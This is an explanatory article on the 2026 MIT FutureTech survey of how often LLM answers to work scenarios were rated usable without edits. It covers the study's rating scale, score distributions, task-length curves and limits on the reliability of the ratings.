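# "Minimally sufficient" AI work in the 2026 MIT FutureTech task study

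## The study and what it asked

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), by nine researchers at MIT's FutureTech research group, is a survey of how well AI does the written parts of people's jobs. The researchers gave thousands of short work scenarios to 41 large language models (LLMs), AI systems that take in and produce text. People with experience in the relevant occupations graded the answers. Across all the models, the researchers found that 60% of answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's output, and 27% were better.

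These figures are cumulative, so the top 27% of answers also count towards the two larger shares. "Minimally sufficient", the phrase the press took up, is the study's term for the lowest passing score, a 7 on a scale from 1 to 9. An 8 means average quality and a 9 means superior quality. The headline figure of 60% covers every answer that scored 7 or higher, and most of those scored an 8 or a 9.

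The 60% is also a share of answers rather than of tasks. Five of the 41 models answered each scenario, so a single scenario could produce both passes and failures. The authors sometimes write, as shorthand, that models could complete "60% of tasks", but a task that three models pass and two fail is hard to count as either done or not done.

The average covers models of very different strength, dating from June 2023 to August 2025. The most capable models do somewhat better, at about two-thirds, according to *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, a commentary by Thompson and Damian Saccocio (2026).

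### Who ran it and who paid

MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and its Initiative on the Digital Economy jointly formed FutureTech, according to Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school. Neil Thompson directs the group and is the last of the paper's nine authors. The lead author is Matthias Mertens, a research scientist there who mostly studies firms' productivity and market power. Thompson told Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, that the group has more than 100 people, about half of them computer scientists and half economists. The study draws on both fields. It tests what models can do, but its test items come from a labour-market database and its graders are workers.

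The paper's acknowledgements list two funders, Open Philanthropy and "a technology company". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Well before this survey, it recommended a grant of $13,277,348 over four years for Thompson to hire staff and expand the lab, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Mertens and colleagues do not name the technology company, though readers might reasonably want to know which it is, since many of the models tested are commercial products. MIT FutureTech lists Accenture and IBM among its general funders, but the list does not connect either firm with this paper.

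### Tasks and jobs

The work scenarios start from O*NET, a database of occupations that the U.S. Department of Labor keeps current through ongoing surveys of workers or, for some occupations, experts. It includes task statements of about a sentence for each occupation's tasks. The release that the MIT group used contains 18,786 task statements across more than 900 occupations.

Task statements such as "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes" are too general to give to a model, so the researchers had an LLM write concrete scenarios, which they call task instances. In the instance for that statement, a restaurant's payment system has just gone down and a party of five wants three handwritten checks. Food and alcohol are taxed at different rates, appetizers are half price before six, the manager has waived the charge for the nachos, and one guest has a gift card. The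 paper gives this as an example of a five-minute task. A task at the other end of the range, designing a nine-month programme to develop future supervisors at a manufacturing firm with two sites and a unionised workforce, takes about a week.

A job is made up of such tasks and usually others that a text generator cannot do. A waiter writes up checks but also carries plates and handles complaints. A model that gets every check right has taken over only one of those tasks. At an MIT conference in April 2026, Thompson also said that losing tasks is different from losing jobs, as Krass reported in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*

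What happens to a job depends a good deal on which of its tasks are automated. Thompson's commentary contrasts taxi drivers, whose wages fell when satellite navigation took over the part of the job that needed expertise, with proofreaders, whose wages rose when software took over the routine part and the remaining work demanded more skill. The survey measures whether a model's answer to a task is acceptable, and has no data on what then happens to the task, the job or wages.

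### Waves or a tide

Mertens and colleagues graded the quality of AI work to find out whether AI progress comes as "crashing waves", in which models quickly go from nearly always failing at some set of tasks to nearly always succeeding, or as a "rising tide", in which they get steadily better at short and long tasks alike. They distinguished the two by how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Workers would have some warning of a tide but not of a wave. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found a steep fall on research and software tasks, which fits the wave picture. The fall in the MIT data is gentle. If the acceptance rate is 60% at one task length, it is about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. The drop would be about 26 points with the slope that Mertens and colleagues obtained when they re-estimated METR's curve.

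Quality comes into this as the definition of success. The authors fitted a logistic curve,

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \log_{10} T),$$

where $T$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\Lambda$ is the S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability, $\alpha$ sets the overall height of the curve and $\beta$ its steepness. If success means a score of 7 or more, $\beta$ is −0.27. The figure for METR's tasks is −1.08, and it stays close to that (−0.99) without the very shortest ones. The authors suspect that the kind of task explains more of the gap. METR's tasks tend to have a definite right answer, such as a bug to find, whereas most of the MIT scenarios are open-ended and a person has to judge the result. That seems plausible, though it also means that the two slopes differ in what counts as success as well as in the work itself.

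Mertens and colleagues then raised the pass mark and fitted the curve again. The slope hardly changed, at −0.26 for average quality or better and −0.21 for superior quality. The case for a tide therefore depends little on the pass mark, although the success rate depends on it heavily. On the fitted curves, an answer to a ten-hour task has about a 57% chance of scoring at least 7 and about a 25% chance of scoring 9. That difference matters a great deal to an employer deciding whether to use the answers.

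### Two versions, and where "11,000 tasks" comes from

The paper has appeared in two versions, and their numbers circulate side by side.

| | April 2026 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording in the title | "Preliminary Findings" | "Findings" |
| Ratings of AI answers | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Tasks rated | over 3,000 | 6,648 (as 12,078 task instances) |
| Answers usable without edits | 60% | 60% |

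The July version replaces the April one, and undated figures from the study are from July from here on. The acceptance rate stayed at 60% while the number of ratings more than tripled, which is mildly reassuring about the early result. It is less reassuring about any bias in how the researchers chose tasks or graders, because a larger sample collected in the same way would have the same bias.

Krass gives a third count, "over 11,000" tasks, in the same article as the April figures of 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings. These figures all refer to one survey, which draws its tasks from the pool of over 11,000.

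The researchers began with all 18,786 task statements in the database and had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, pick out the 11,768 where an LLM might cut a worker's time by at least 10%. They dropped 232 for which they could not generate enough valid scenarios, leaving 11,536 that they planned to cover eventually in the survey. By July, workers had rated answers for 6,648 of those, a little under 60% of the planned tasks and about 35% of the database.

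The filter removed 7,018 task statements before the rating began, largely because they describe physical work. The headline 60% therefore covers only work that is at least partly text-based and that an LLM had already flagged as promising for LLMs. It is not an estimate of how much of all work AI can do.

### Substitution and assistance

Substitution means that AI completes a task a worker would otherwise have done, while assistance means that AI output helps a worker who still revises or completes it. Mertens and colleagues call these automation and augmentation, and they tie both to the rating scale. An answer scored 1 to 3 is not useful. An answer scored 4 to 6 is useful once a person has edited it, which counts as assistance. An answer scored 7 or higher needs no edits and counts as potential substitution.

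The raters judged how a hypothetical manager would receive each answer, and no one in the survey lost a task to a model. Every scenario also included all the information needed to complete the task, which someone in an office would have to gather first. Mertens told Murray that the success rates do not show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today.

The pass mark matters when AI replaces a worker because nobody improves the answer before the customer or colleague receives it. Meeting the minimum is enough for some work. A restaurant check with the right total is about as good as a check can be, so an employer gains little by requiring a 9. But a minimally sufficient presentation to a client's executives may be worse than what the firm's own staff would have produced. For an employer who wants to maintain current quality, the relevant figure is the 49.7% of answers that reached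 average quality or better, and it is probably lower for one replacing an unusually good worker.

When AI assists a worker, the bar is the point at which the worker can stop editing. A draft that falls just short of it may save an hour, but a much worse one may take longer to fix than to write from scratch. If the employer raises the bar, some answers that would have been used unedited now need a worker to finish them, so the same model assists a worker instead of replacing one.

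Thompson points out that a two-thirds success rate could mean that AI handles some tasks well every time and others badly, or that it succeeds at any given task only some of the time. In the first case, a firm can learn which tasks to hand over. In the second, someone has to read every answer to find the third that fail. A rating of 7 means that an answer could have gone out unchanged, but the survey did not test whether a firm could have known that without paying someone to check.

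## How an AI answer got its score

Every score in the survey is one worker's judgement of one answer to one scenario. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), a later paper on the same survey by two members of the MIT team, reports that no second worker rated the same answer. Before the rating began, LLMs screened the tasks, wrote the scenarios and checked them. The two models that did this were also among the 41 that wrote the answers. The restaurant check is a convenient example of this procedure because anyone can add up the bill.

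### Choosing the tasks

The researchers first used GPT-4 to screen the task statements, including the one about preparing checks. They gave it each occupation and task and asked how much time a worker of average expertise would save by using a text-only LLM, with no loss of quality. GPT-4 picked one of five labels, which ranged from saving 10% or less to saving more than 75%. The instructions gave surgery and hands-on equipment repair as examples of the lowest label, and drafting emails as an example of the highest. The researchers kept all 11,768 tasks that GPT-4 rated above the lowest label.

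A 10% time saving is a low threshold. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2024), an earlier study of which jobs LLMs might affect, used 50%. Mertens and colleagues chose the lower figure to cover a wider range of tasks, so the survey includes some where an LLM can help with only a small part of the work. One example in the instructions is a scientific experiment in which the LLM helps to document the protocol.

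GPT-4 also estimated the savings from LLMs connected to other software and from models that handle images, audio and video. The researchers did not use those estimates to select tasks.

### Writing and filtering the scenarios

For each remaining task, GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, wrote six scenarios. The researchers told it to describe a single situation that could come up in regular work, in no more than 150 words and at a difficulty suited to an experienced worker with the usual training for the job. It was to avoid exam-style questions, use plain language for vocational roles, and include technical details only where the task needs them. The restaurant check, for example, comes with menu prices and two tax rates.

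GPT-5 then checked the scenarios against three requirements. One was that the work could be completed with text alone, so drafting an email would qualify but sending it would not. Another was that the scenario contained all the information needed for the answer, apart from general knowledge that an LLM would have or could look up.

Finally, the scenario had to cover a meaningful part of the original task. GPT-5 estimated the share covered, and its instructions included one example of low coverage and one of high coverage. Writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers at most 10% of a home health aide's task, because the aide's job is to give the help. The high-coverage example was drafting a user manual from a list of features, which covers at least 90% of a technical writer's task.

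This last check is harder to apply than the other two, and some scenarios seem to have passed too easily. In one, from the task "Assist students who need extra help with their coursework outside of class," a student with dyslexia has a literary analysis due the next day, with a vague thesis and inconsistent citations, and the model has to outline how to run a 30-minute video call. A model that does well has planned a tutoring session without tutoring the student.

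When a scenario failed a check, GPT-5 wrote a replacement, for up to ten rounds per task. The 11,536 tasks that remained had six valid scenarios each, or 69,216 in total. The survey needed only two per task, which left spares in case the human raters rejected some.

### The models and their instructions

The researchers wanted a mix of models, so they set up five groups: big, medium, small, old, and a "wild card" group for reasoning models and others that did not fit by size. The pool has 21 proprietary models, which companies keep under their own control, and 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each group includes both types.

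GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest models available when the survey began. The list also includes much weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Big models typically have more than 200 billion. The list counts GPT-5 twice, with and without its "thinking" mode. Because GPT-5 is on the list, it could be answering a scenario that it had written itself.

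All the models received the same prompt and ran on their default settings. The prompt named the occupation and task, presented the scenario and asked for a clear, well-structured answer of at most 700 words. Mertens and colleagues kept the prompt identical so that differences in scores would reflect the models and not the prompt writer's skill. A firm that used one model every day would probably adapt its instructions to that model and might get better answers than the survey did.

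Answers were limited to 700 words because the raters had several to read. The same limit applied to a five-minute restaurant check and to the week-long job of designing a nine-month training programme for future supervisors. That is plenty of room for the restaurant check, but only enough for a sketch of the programme.

### The raters

The raters were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and the survey opened on 22 September 2025. Raters had to live in the United States, have a Prolific approval rating of at least 75% and have at least six months' experience in the occupation they were rating. Lyu and Thompson describe that experience as self-reported. In the April version, the experience requirement had excluded 21% of the people who tried to take the survey. Murray calls the raters "expert workers", which is fair in that they had reported doing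 the job, but six months' experience was enough to qualify.

A rater with experience as a waiter would first choose a task, such as preparing checks, from a list for that occupation. The rater then saw one scenario and had to say whether they understood it, whether it was realistic and whether it was representative of the task. If any answer was no, the rater got a different scenario. The researchers also withdrew any scenario that a rater judged unrealistic or unrepresentative, so no other rater saw it.

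Once a scenario had passed, the same person read and scored five answers to it, each from a different model. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. This should have limited the effect of raters' feelings about AI on the scores, although some may well have guessed. The answers appeared in a fixed order until early February 2026, when the researchers began randomising it.

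The raters also reported how difficult the task was, how often it came up in the job and how long it would take a person. The study's success curves use those time estimates as the task lengths. For example, the five minutes the paper gives for the restaurant check is a rater's estimate, not a measured time. Apart from a small pilot group, the raters gave their estimates after reading the AI answers.

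### Which ratings the researchers kept

After scoring the fifth answer, each rater said how much they agreed that they had enough information and context to judge the answers accurately. The researchers kept the ratings only if the rater agreed or strongly agreed.

The survey also contained four attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading properly. Anyone who failed more than one was out, and in the April version that removed 9.8% of participants. The researchers also discarded responses from people who

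- gave nearly the same score to everything,
- reported implausible task times,
- spent very little time on the survey pages or showed no measurable engagement with them, or
- contradicted themselves.

In total, the researchers had discarded about 34.6% of the collected data by April and 43% by July. Lyu and Thompson note that the study preregistered its screens for quality and experience, meaning the researchers put the rules on record in advance.

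### The scale

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would view it. The table gives the meaning of each score, in wording close to the survey's, and the July version's interpretation of each band of scores.

| Score | Meaning | Reading in the July version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not useful: complete rework, start over from scratch | No substitution |
| 2 | Not useful: extensive rework, almost everything must change | No substitution |
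| 3 | Not useful: substantial rework, most elements must change | No substitution |
| 4 | Useful with edits: major edits, substantial work | Assistance |
| 5 | Useful with edits: moderate edits, some work | Assistance |
| 6 | Useful with edits: minor edits, some refinement | Assistance |
| 7 | Useful as is: minimally sufficient without edits | Potential substitution |
| 8 | Useful as is: average quality without edits | Potential substitution |
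| 9 | Useful as is: superior quality without edits | Potential substitution |

On the scale up to 6, a higher score means the answer needs less work to fix. From 7 upwards, the answer doesn't have to be fixed, and a higher score means it compares better with what a human worker would produce. A 7 means only that the manager would accept the answer without edits, though editing might still improve it.

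The mention of a manager also matters, because a rater who would have written the answer differently could still give it a 7 if they thought their boss would accept it. The score is a worker's prediction of someone else's reaction, which for many office tasks is probably closer to how work gets accepted than the worker's own taste.

To calculate the acceptance rate, the researchers turn each score into a yes or a no. Lyu and Thompson give the hypothetical case of a worker with paralegal experience who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Three count as acceptable. Two would pass if the standard were average quality, and only one would if it were superior quality. The summary that scored 6 fails all three standards, just as a 1 would, even though a paralegal could have it ready after minor edits.

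### Adding up the restaurant check

Mertens and colleagues print a good and a bad answer to the restaurant scenario. The difference is in the charge for a plate of calamari. It costs $12 on the menu, and the half-price offer before six o'clock reduces that to $6. Two groups at the table are sharing it, so each should pay $3.

The bad answer charged each group 6 dollars for its half of the calamari instead of 3. It halved the price once instead of twice, which also made the tax too high. Check A has a burger at 14 dollars, a pasta at 16 and half the calamari. With the calamari at 3 dollars, the food comes to 33 dollars and the 8% tax to 2.64. At 6 dollars, the food comes to 36 and the tax to 2.88. Two cocktails add 22 dollars plus 10% tax, or 24.20, in both answers.

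| Total in dollars | Bad answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check A (burger, pasta, two cocktails, half the calamari) | 63.08 | 59.84 |
| Check B (salmon, free nachos, gift card) | 8.76 | 8.76 |
| Check C (beer, half the calamari) | 13.08 | 9.84 |
| Whole table | 84.92 | 78.44 |

Everything else in the bad answer is correct. It applied the right tax rates, left the nachos untaxed and took $15 off Check B for the gift card after adding the tax. But two of the three checks are each $3.24 too high. The rater noted that the answer contained factual errors.

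The paper does not give the score for either answer. Correcting the bad one would take a minute, which seems to count as minor edits under the scale's wording. But someone would first have to spot the error, and the calamari line looks plausible because it shows "50% off" next to a price that is half the menu price.

### What raters disliked in open-ended work

In one of the open-ended scenarios, a network administrator has seven days to train 25 staff, some of them remote, to use a new Microsoft sign-in system before the old method stops working. The task is to plan a live session of 60 to 90 minutes with a hands-on exercise. The plan has to cover common failures, include a reference guide and a short quiz, and accommodate one visually impaired attendee.

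The rater found the bad answer confusing and incomplete, and said it missed steps. The answer has a heading for nearly every requirement but often very little underneath. The quiz section contains only the words "Take Post-Training Quiz". The answer's accessibility suggestions include sign language interpretation, which would not help someone who has trouble seeing.

The good answer gives a number of minutes for each part of the session, 70 in all, and includes instructions for when a phone notification fails to arrive. Its plan for the visually impaired attendee is to test their screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud) and describe every visual step in words. But it does not contain the quiz or the reference guide either. The administrator is supposed to send out links to them, so somebody would still have to write both.

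Another scenario asks for a weekend roster for a 150-room hotel with a wedding on Saturday, a broken lift and two housekeepers calling out. The staff may work at most 760 hours in total, with no shift longer than ten hours and twelve hours' rest between shifts. The bad answer lists how many people work each shift and states that the roster meets the rules. The rater called it confusing and said it missed steps, and Mertens and colleagues add that it doesn't show the hours.

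The bad roster's claim about the budget is true, since the shifts it lists add up to 402 hours. But a manager would have to add them up to check this, and could not check the rest periods because the roster does not say who is working when. The good answer gives about half of the staff placeholder names, lists the hours for every shift and correctly reports a total of 514. That is 112 more hours than the bad roster uses, and nothing in the scenario makes either total the right amount of labour.

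## How many answers were only just acceptable

Only about one answer in ten scored exactly 7, the lowest passing score. Mertens and colleagues publish cumulative shares, so the share at each score comes from subtraction. In the July data, 60.0% of answers scored 7 or higher and 49.7% scored 8 or higher, so 10.3% scored exactly 7. Since 27.0% scored 9, 22.7% scored exactly 8. The table applies these shares to the 60,845 ratings, and its last column excludes failing answers.

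| Score | Share of all answers | Approximate number | Share of acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (superior quality) | 27.0% | 16,400 | 45% |
| 8 (average quality) | 22.7% | 13,800 | 38% |
| 7 (minimally sufficient) | 10.3% | 6,300 | 17% |
| 1 to 6 (needs edits or rework) | 40.0% | 24,300 | – |

Most answers were acceptable, and a minority were better than an average worker's. Only about one in six of the acceptable answers was minimally sufficient, with a score of exactly 7, and more than twice as many scored 9. Fortune (2026) reported that models "scored a 7 in roughly 65% of tasks", but that figure covers scores of 7 or higher.

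The mean and median are easy to misread as showing that a typical answer only just passed. In July the mean score was 6.92 (6.88 in April) and the median was 7. The mean is close to 7 because the 8s and 9s offset the failures. If every acceptable answer had scored exactly 7, the mean could have been at most 6.6, even with every failing answer at 6. The median was only narrowly 7, and would have been 8 if about 200 of the 7s had been 8s.

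The most common passing score was 9. It was probably also the most common score overall, because a failing score could be more common only if more than two-thirds of the failing answers received it.

A score of 8 means the answer is as good as an average worker's. Of the answers, 27% were rated better than that, 23% about as good and 50% worse. The worse half includes the 10% that a manager would have accepted anyway. Raters relied on their own idea of an average worker, because all five answers they read came from models. A 9 covers everything from slightly above average to outstanding, so plenty of human work would presumably score 9 too.

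Chance has little effect on these shares. The standard error on the 60% would be less than half a percentage point even if the five answers to each of the 12,078 scenarios counted as one observation.

### The 40% that failed

The mean makes it possible to work out how bad the failing answers were on average. Multiplying each passing score by its share and adding the results gives 4.97, which is what the acceptable answers contribute to the mean of 6.92. The remaining 1.95 has to come from the 40% that failed:

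$$\frac{6.92 - (0.103 \times 7 + 0.227 \times 8 + 0.270 \times 9)}{0.400} \approx 4.9$$

The average failing answer therefore scored about 4.9. On the raters' scale, a 5 means that the answer is useful after moderate edits.

The 10th percentile of the scores is 4, so at most about a tenth of all answers scored 1 to 3, the range for answers that are not useful. At least 30% must then have scored 4 to 6, which is at least three-quarters of the failures. Some answers did score below 4, because the standard deviation of 1.94 is too large for every score to have been 4 or higher.

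By this calculation, at least nine in ten answers were useful, either as they stood or after editing. This is a weaker claim than the 60% figure because it includes answers that scored 4, which need major edits. The scores don't measure how long those edits would take.

### Short and long tasks

All three shares fall as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted their logistic curve separately for each pass mark:

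$$\Pr(\text{score} \ge 7) = \Lambda(1.02 - 0.27 \log_{10} T)$$

$$\Pr(\text{score} \ge 8) = \Lambda(0.57 - 0.26 \log_{10} T)$$

$$\Pr(\text{score} = 9) = \Lambda(-0.52 - 0.21 \log_{10} T)$$

Here $T$ is the time a person would need, in minutes. The paper does not give the unit for these formulas, but with $T$ in minutes, the curves match the overall shares of 60%, 50% and 27% at the median task length of 2.75 hours. With $T$ in hours, the first curve would give 71% instead of 60%.

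The expression in brackets is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. The function $\Lambda(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds into a probability. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of passing, and positive log-odds mean a pass is more likely than a fail.

For a 15-minute task, $\log_{10} T$ is about 1.18, so the log-odds of scoring at least 7 are 1.02 − 0.27 × 1.18, or about 0.70. That is a probability of 67%. The first number in each formula is the log-odds for a one-minute task, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. The number in front of the logarithm is how much the log-odds fall each time the task gets ten times longer. A fall of 0.27 cuts the odds of passing by about 24%.

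The table shows the results of the same calculation for three task lengths.

| Time a person would need | 7 or higher | 8 or higher | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| 2.75 hours | 60% | 50% | 27% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

These lengths cover most of the survey's range. In the April data, a tenth of the scenarios took 25 minutes or less and a tenth took 30 hours or more.

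At all three task lengths, about 10% of answers only just pass, with a score of exactly 7 (the "7 or higher" share minus the "8 or higher" share). As task length increases from 15 minutes to 40 hours, the share of failing answers rises from 33% to 47%, and the share scoring 8 or 9 falls from 57% to 42%. Even at 40 hours, there are about twice as many 9s as 7s.

One four-hour scenario involves preparing a 10–12 slide presentation for a customer's executives about a software project that is three weeks late. The slides must also explain why one internal system shows the project as 65% complete and another as 58%. For a task of that length, the curves give a 59% chance of an acceptable answer, a 49% chance of one at least as good as an average worker's and a 26% chance of a better one. Roughly one answer in ten would be good enough to present but worse than an average project manager's slides.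 These figures are averages for four-hour tasks, and this presentation could be easier or harder than average.

Because the curves are flat, the length of task that AI can complete half the time depends heavily on the pass mark. The fitted curve reaches 50% at about 100 hours with a pass mark of 7, and at about two and a half hours with a pass mark of 8. The curve for superior quality is below 50% at every length, starting at 37% for a one-minute task. The 100-hour figure also depends on the long end of the range, where the survey has few tasks.

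Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates rather than by the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. When the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, a slight upward shift can increase that length enormously, even though AI can do very little extra work.

Task length is also a poor guide to whether any single answer will pass, although the curves describe a real pattern across tens of thousands of answers. The curve for scores of 7 or higher has a pseudo-R² of 0.005, where zero means the model does no better than predicting the overall average every time.

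### Differences between kinds of work

O*NET groups occupations into job families, and the acceptance rate in July ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The 69.0% covers only work such as writing instructions or records, not the repairs themselves.

The April results show a similar pattern in other families. The acceptance rate was 71.0% for construction and extraction and 70.6% for transportation, compared with 55.9% for computer and mathematical work and 52.7% for management. Office and administrative support was in between, at 63.2%. The written part of a manual job may be simpler than a manager's written work, or people in those jobs may expect less polish from it. The acceptance rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

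The highest and lowest acceptance rates should be treated with some caution because they come from small groups. In April, the installation family had only 120 rated answers (24 scenarios with five answers each) and an acceptance rate of 72.5%. The legal family had 250 answers and a rate of 46.8%. Both rates moved towards the middle as more ratings came in, which often happens with extreme results from small samples. Murray gives "more than 70%" for installation, maintenance and repair, which matches the April figure but is slightly too high for July.

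Murray also puts the share of text-based tasks that AI can complete without edits at 50% to 75%. This range comes from the paper's statement that models can do a minimally sufficient job on "roughly half to three-quarters" of the tasks. It is consistent with the overall 60% because acceptance rates vary with the kind of work and the length of the task. The fitted curve, for example, falls from about 73% for a one-minute task to about 50% for a 100-hour task.

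Some of the decline with task length comes from differences between occupations. With controls for the raters' demographics, the slope is −0.24. When the researchers also control for occupation, to compare longer and shorter tasks within the same occupation, the slope shrinks to −0.17. Occupations with longer tasks seem to have lower acceptance rates for other reasons too.

The job-family results use only the pass mark of 7. They show that fewer legal answers passed, but not whether the passing answers mostly scored 7 or 9. This difference matters to a law firm because a contract clause that barely meets the requirements may cost more later than one that obviously needs fixing.

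### What the 60% averages over

Old and weak models such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo count towards the 60% alongside GPT-5. Of the 41 models, 16 date from 2023 or 2024.

Mertens and colleagues use 31,596 of the 60,845 ratings when they analyse only frontier models, which they count as the strongest available in each quarter. Nearly half of the answers behind the 60% figure therefore came from models that were not on the frontier in any quarter they studied.

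To compare large and small models, the researchers divided the pool at an estimated 100 billion parameters, which put 20 models in the large group and 21 in the small one. The results below are for a task of median length and are calculated from their regressions.

| Quality of answer | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | 64% | 56% |
| 8 or higher | 54% | 46% |
| 9 | 30% | 25% |

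Large models meet every pass mark more often than small models, but the two groups' acceptable answers have almost the same mix of scores. About 16% of the large models' acceptable answers scored exactly 7, compared with 18% for the small models. The shares rated superior, with a score of 9, were 46% and 44%.

The large models' advantage at the pass mark of 7 also varies with task length, from about 9 percentage points for a 15-minute task to less than 6 for a 40-hour one. Large models still do better when the researchers account for whether a model came out before or after the start of 2025, so age does not explain the whole gap. Newer models also do better, by a similar amount on short and long tasks.

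The weaker models lower the average only a little. Leaving out all 21 small models would raise the acceptance rate for a task of median length from 60% to about 64%, so more than a third of the answers would still fail. Task length, model size and whether the model is new together give a pseudo-R² of only 0.014. Most of the difference between passes and fails must come from other factors, perhaps the scenario, the rater or the particular answer the model happened to produce.

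Pooling the models could also have flattened the curve, because averaging steep curves that fall at different task lengths can produce a flat one. Mertens and colleagues looked at the models separately and did not find curves that were systematically steeper than the pooled curve.

The researchers picked the models for variety, not to match the ones people use at work. With fewer old and small models, the acceptance rate would probably have been higher for the same raters and tasks. A firm that has settled on one model needs that model's acceptance rate, preferably on the kind of work the firm does.

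## How far the ratings can be trusted

The 60% acceptance rate is the combined opinion of roughly 12,000 people, each of whom read five answers to one scenario. Some features of the survey probably raised the rate and others lowered it. Mertens and colleagues could test a few of these with their own data, but that data cannot show how well a human worker would have scored or how many mistakes the raters missed.

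### No human answers for comparison

All the answers came from models, so nobody knows what share of human answers the same raters would have passed. The 60% is hard to interpret without that figure, because managers send back plenty of human drafts too. The models would be nearly level with workers who passed 65% of the time on the same scenarios, but far behind workers who passed 95% of the time.

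The scale refers to human work, but each rater relied on their own idea of an average worker. A rater thinking of finished documents that colleagues had already corrected would set a higher standard than one thinking of first drafts. The finding that 49.7% of answers were average or better therefore rests on thousands of individual standards.

The raters did not know that AI had written any of the five answers, so the researchers could have included a human answer among them. Paying someone to do the week-long tasks would have been expensive. Mertens and colleagues do not mention the missing human comparison in their discussion of limitations. Its absence most likely makes the models look worse than they should, because readers tend to compare 60% with 100%, and no workforce gets every draft accepted unedited.

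### One rater per answer

Mertens and colleagues do not report how often raters agree, and they could not have calculated it because only one rater scored each answer.

The closest evidence on how reliable the ratings are comes from a different test, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which professionals compared AI work with human work. Two graders judging the same comparison agreed 71% of the time.

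Disagreement of that size does not simply cancel out in a pass rate. Suppose that a share $p$ of answers deserves to pass and that a rater misjudges any given answer with probability $e$, in either direction. The observed pass rate is then

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e.$$

If $e$ is one in six, two raters would agree on about 72% of answers, close to the OpenAI figure. An observed rate of 60% would then correspond to a true rate of 65%. Raters called 27% of answers superior, but the true share would be only 15.5%, because raters would wrongly put many more answers into that category than they would wrongly leave out. The rate for average quality or better would hardly change, since it is already close to 50%.

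This is only an illustration, and the correction at the top of the scale is probably too large, since few raters would mistake a 4 for a 9. Some disagreement also reflects real differences in what managers want. But erratic scoring would tend to make the 60% slightly too low and the 27% too high.

One person also scored all five answers to a scenario, so a strict rater and a difficult scenario look the same in the data. The rater seems to matter. When Mertens and colleagues add raters' age, education, income and other characteristics to the success curve, its pseudo-R² rises from 0.005 to 0.010, so those characteristics explain about as much as task length does, which is very little. On the fitted curve, a rater 30 years older is about 4 percentage points more likely to pass an answer. Differences between raters should affect comparisons between models less, because a strict rater is strict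 with all five answers.

The raters might also have exaggerated their experience. The researchers could check work histories directly for some occupations, and those raters' responses did not differ meaningfully from the rest.

### Mistakes that a reader would miss

The raters read the answers but did not use them, for example by running a hotel on the weekend roster or teaching the session on the new sign-in system. They caught some mistakes, such as the overcharge for calamari, but a fluent answer with a less obvious mistake could pass.

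Even the hotel roster that Mertens and colleagues print as the good answer contains a mistake. According to its notes, Owen, the runner, is on call from 09:00 to 17:00 every day, but in Saturday's table he works from 08:00 to 16:00. This leaves the last hour of promised cover unfilled on the day of the wedding, when a guest lift is out of order. The mistake is easy to fix, but finding it requires comparing the notes with the table.

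Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that a finished output may be an imperfect guide to how well the model did the task. They expect this to add noise without much bias. That seems too optimistic, because a missed mistake can only raise the score. Raters also sometimes mark down a clumsy answer that would have worked, but clumsy writing is not the usual weakness of language models. The acceptance rate is therefore probably too high, though the size of the error can't be determined from the survey.

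A freelance design job in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that judging work accurately can depend on opening the file. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

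The Center also built an automated judge, an AI agent that inspects the work and decides whether a client would accept it. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. The Center blames the agent's poor command of the design software it needs to inspect the work properly. A person reading a page of text can inspect it better than the agent could inspect these projects, but a judge who cannot try the work out will generally accept too much of it.

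### Scenarios that supply everything

Each scenario contained all the facts, so a model had no files to open, software to operate or colleagues to ask. Mertens and colleagues respond that raters had approved each scenario as realistic and representative, but concede that the design leaves out work that depends on files or repeated exchanges with other people.

A task is easier when its description supplies the facts. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting their task descriptions to an average of 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter descriptions, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

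Models newer than GPT-5 still have this problem. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested newer models on the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context and use tools. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. That is close to the acceptance rate in the MIT survey, but the two figures aren't comparable, because a piece of work can earn 65% of the marks and still be unfinished. The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

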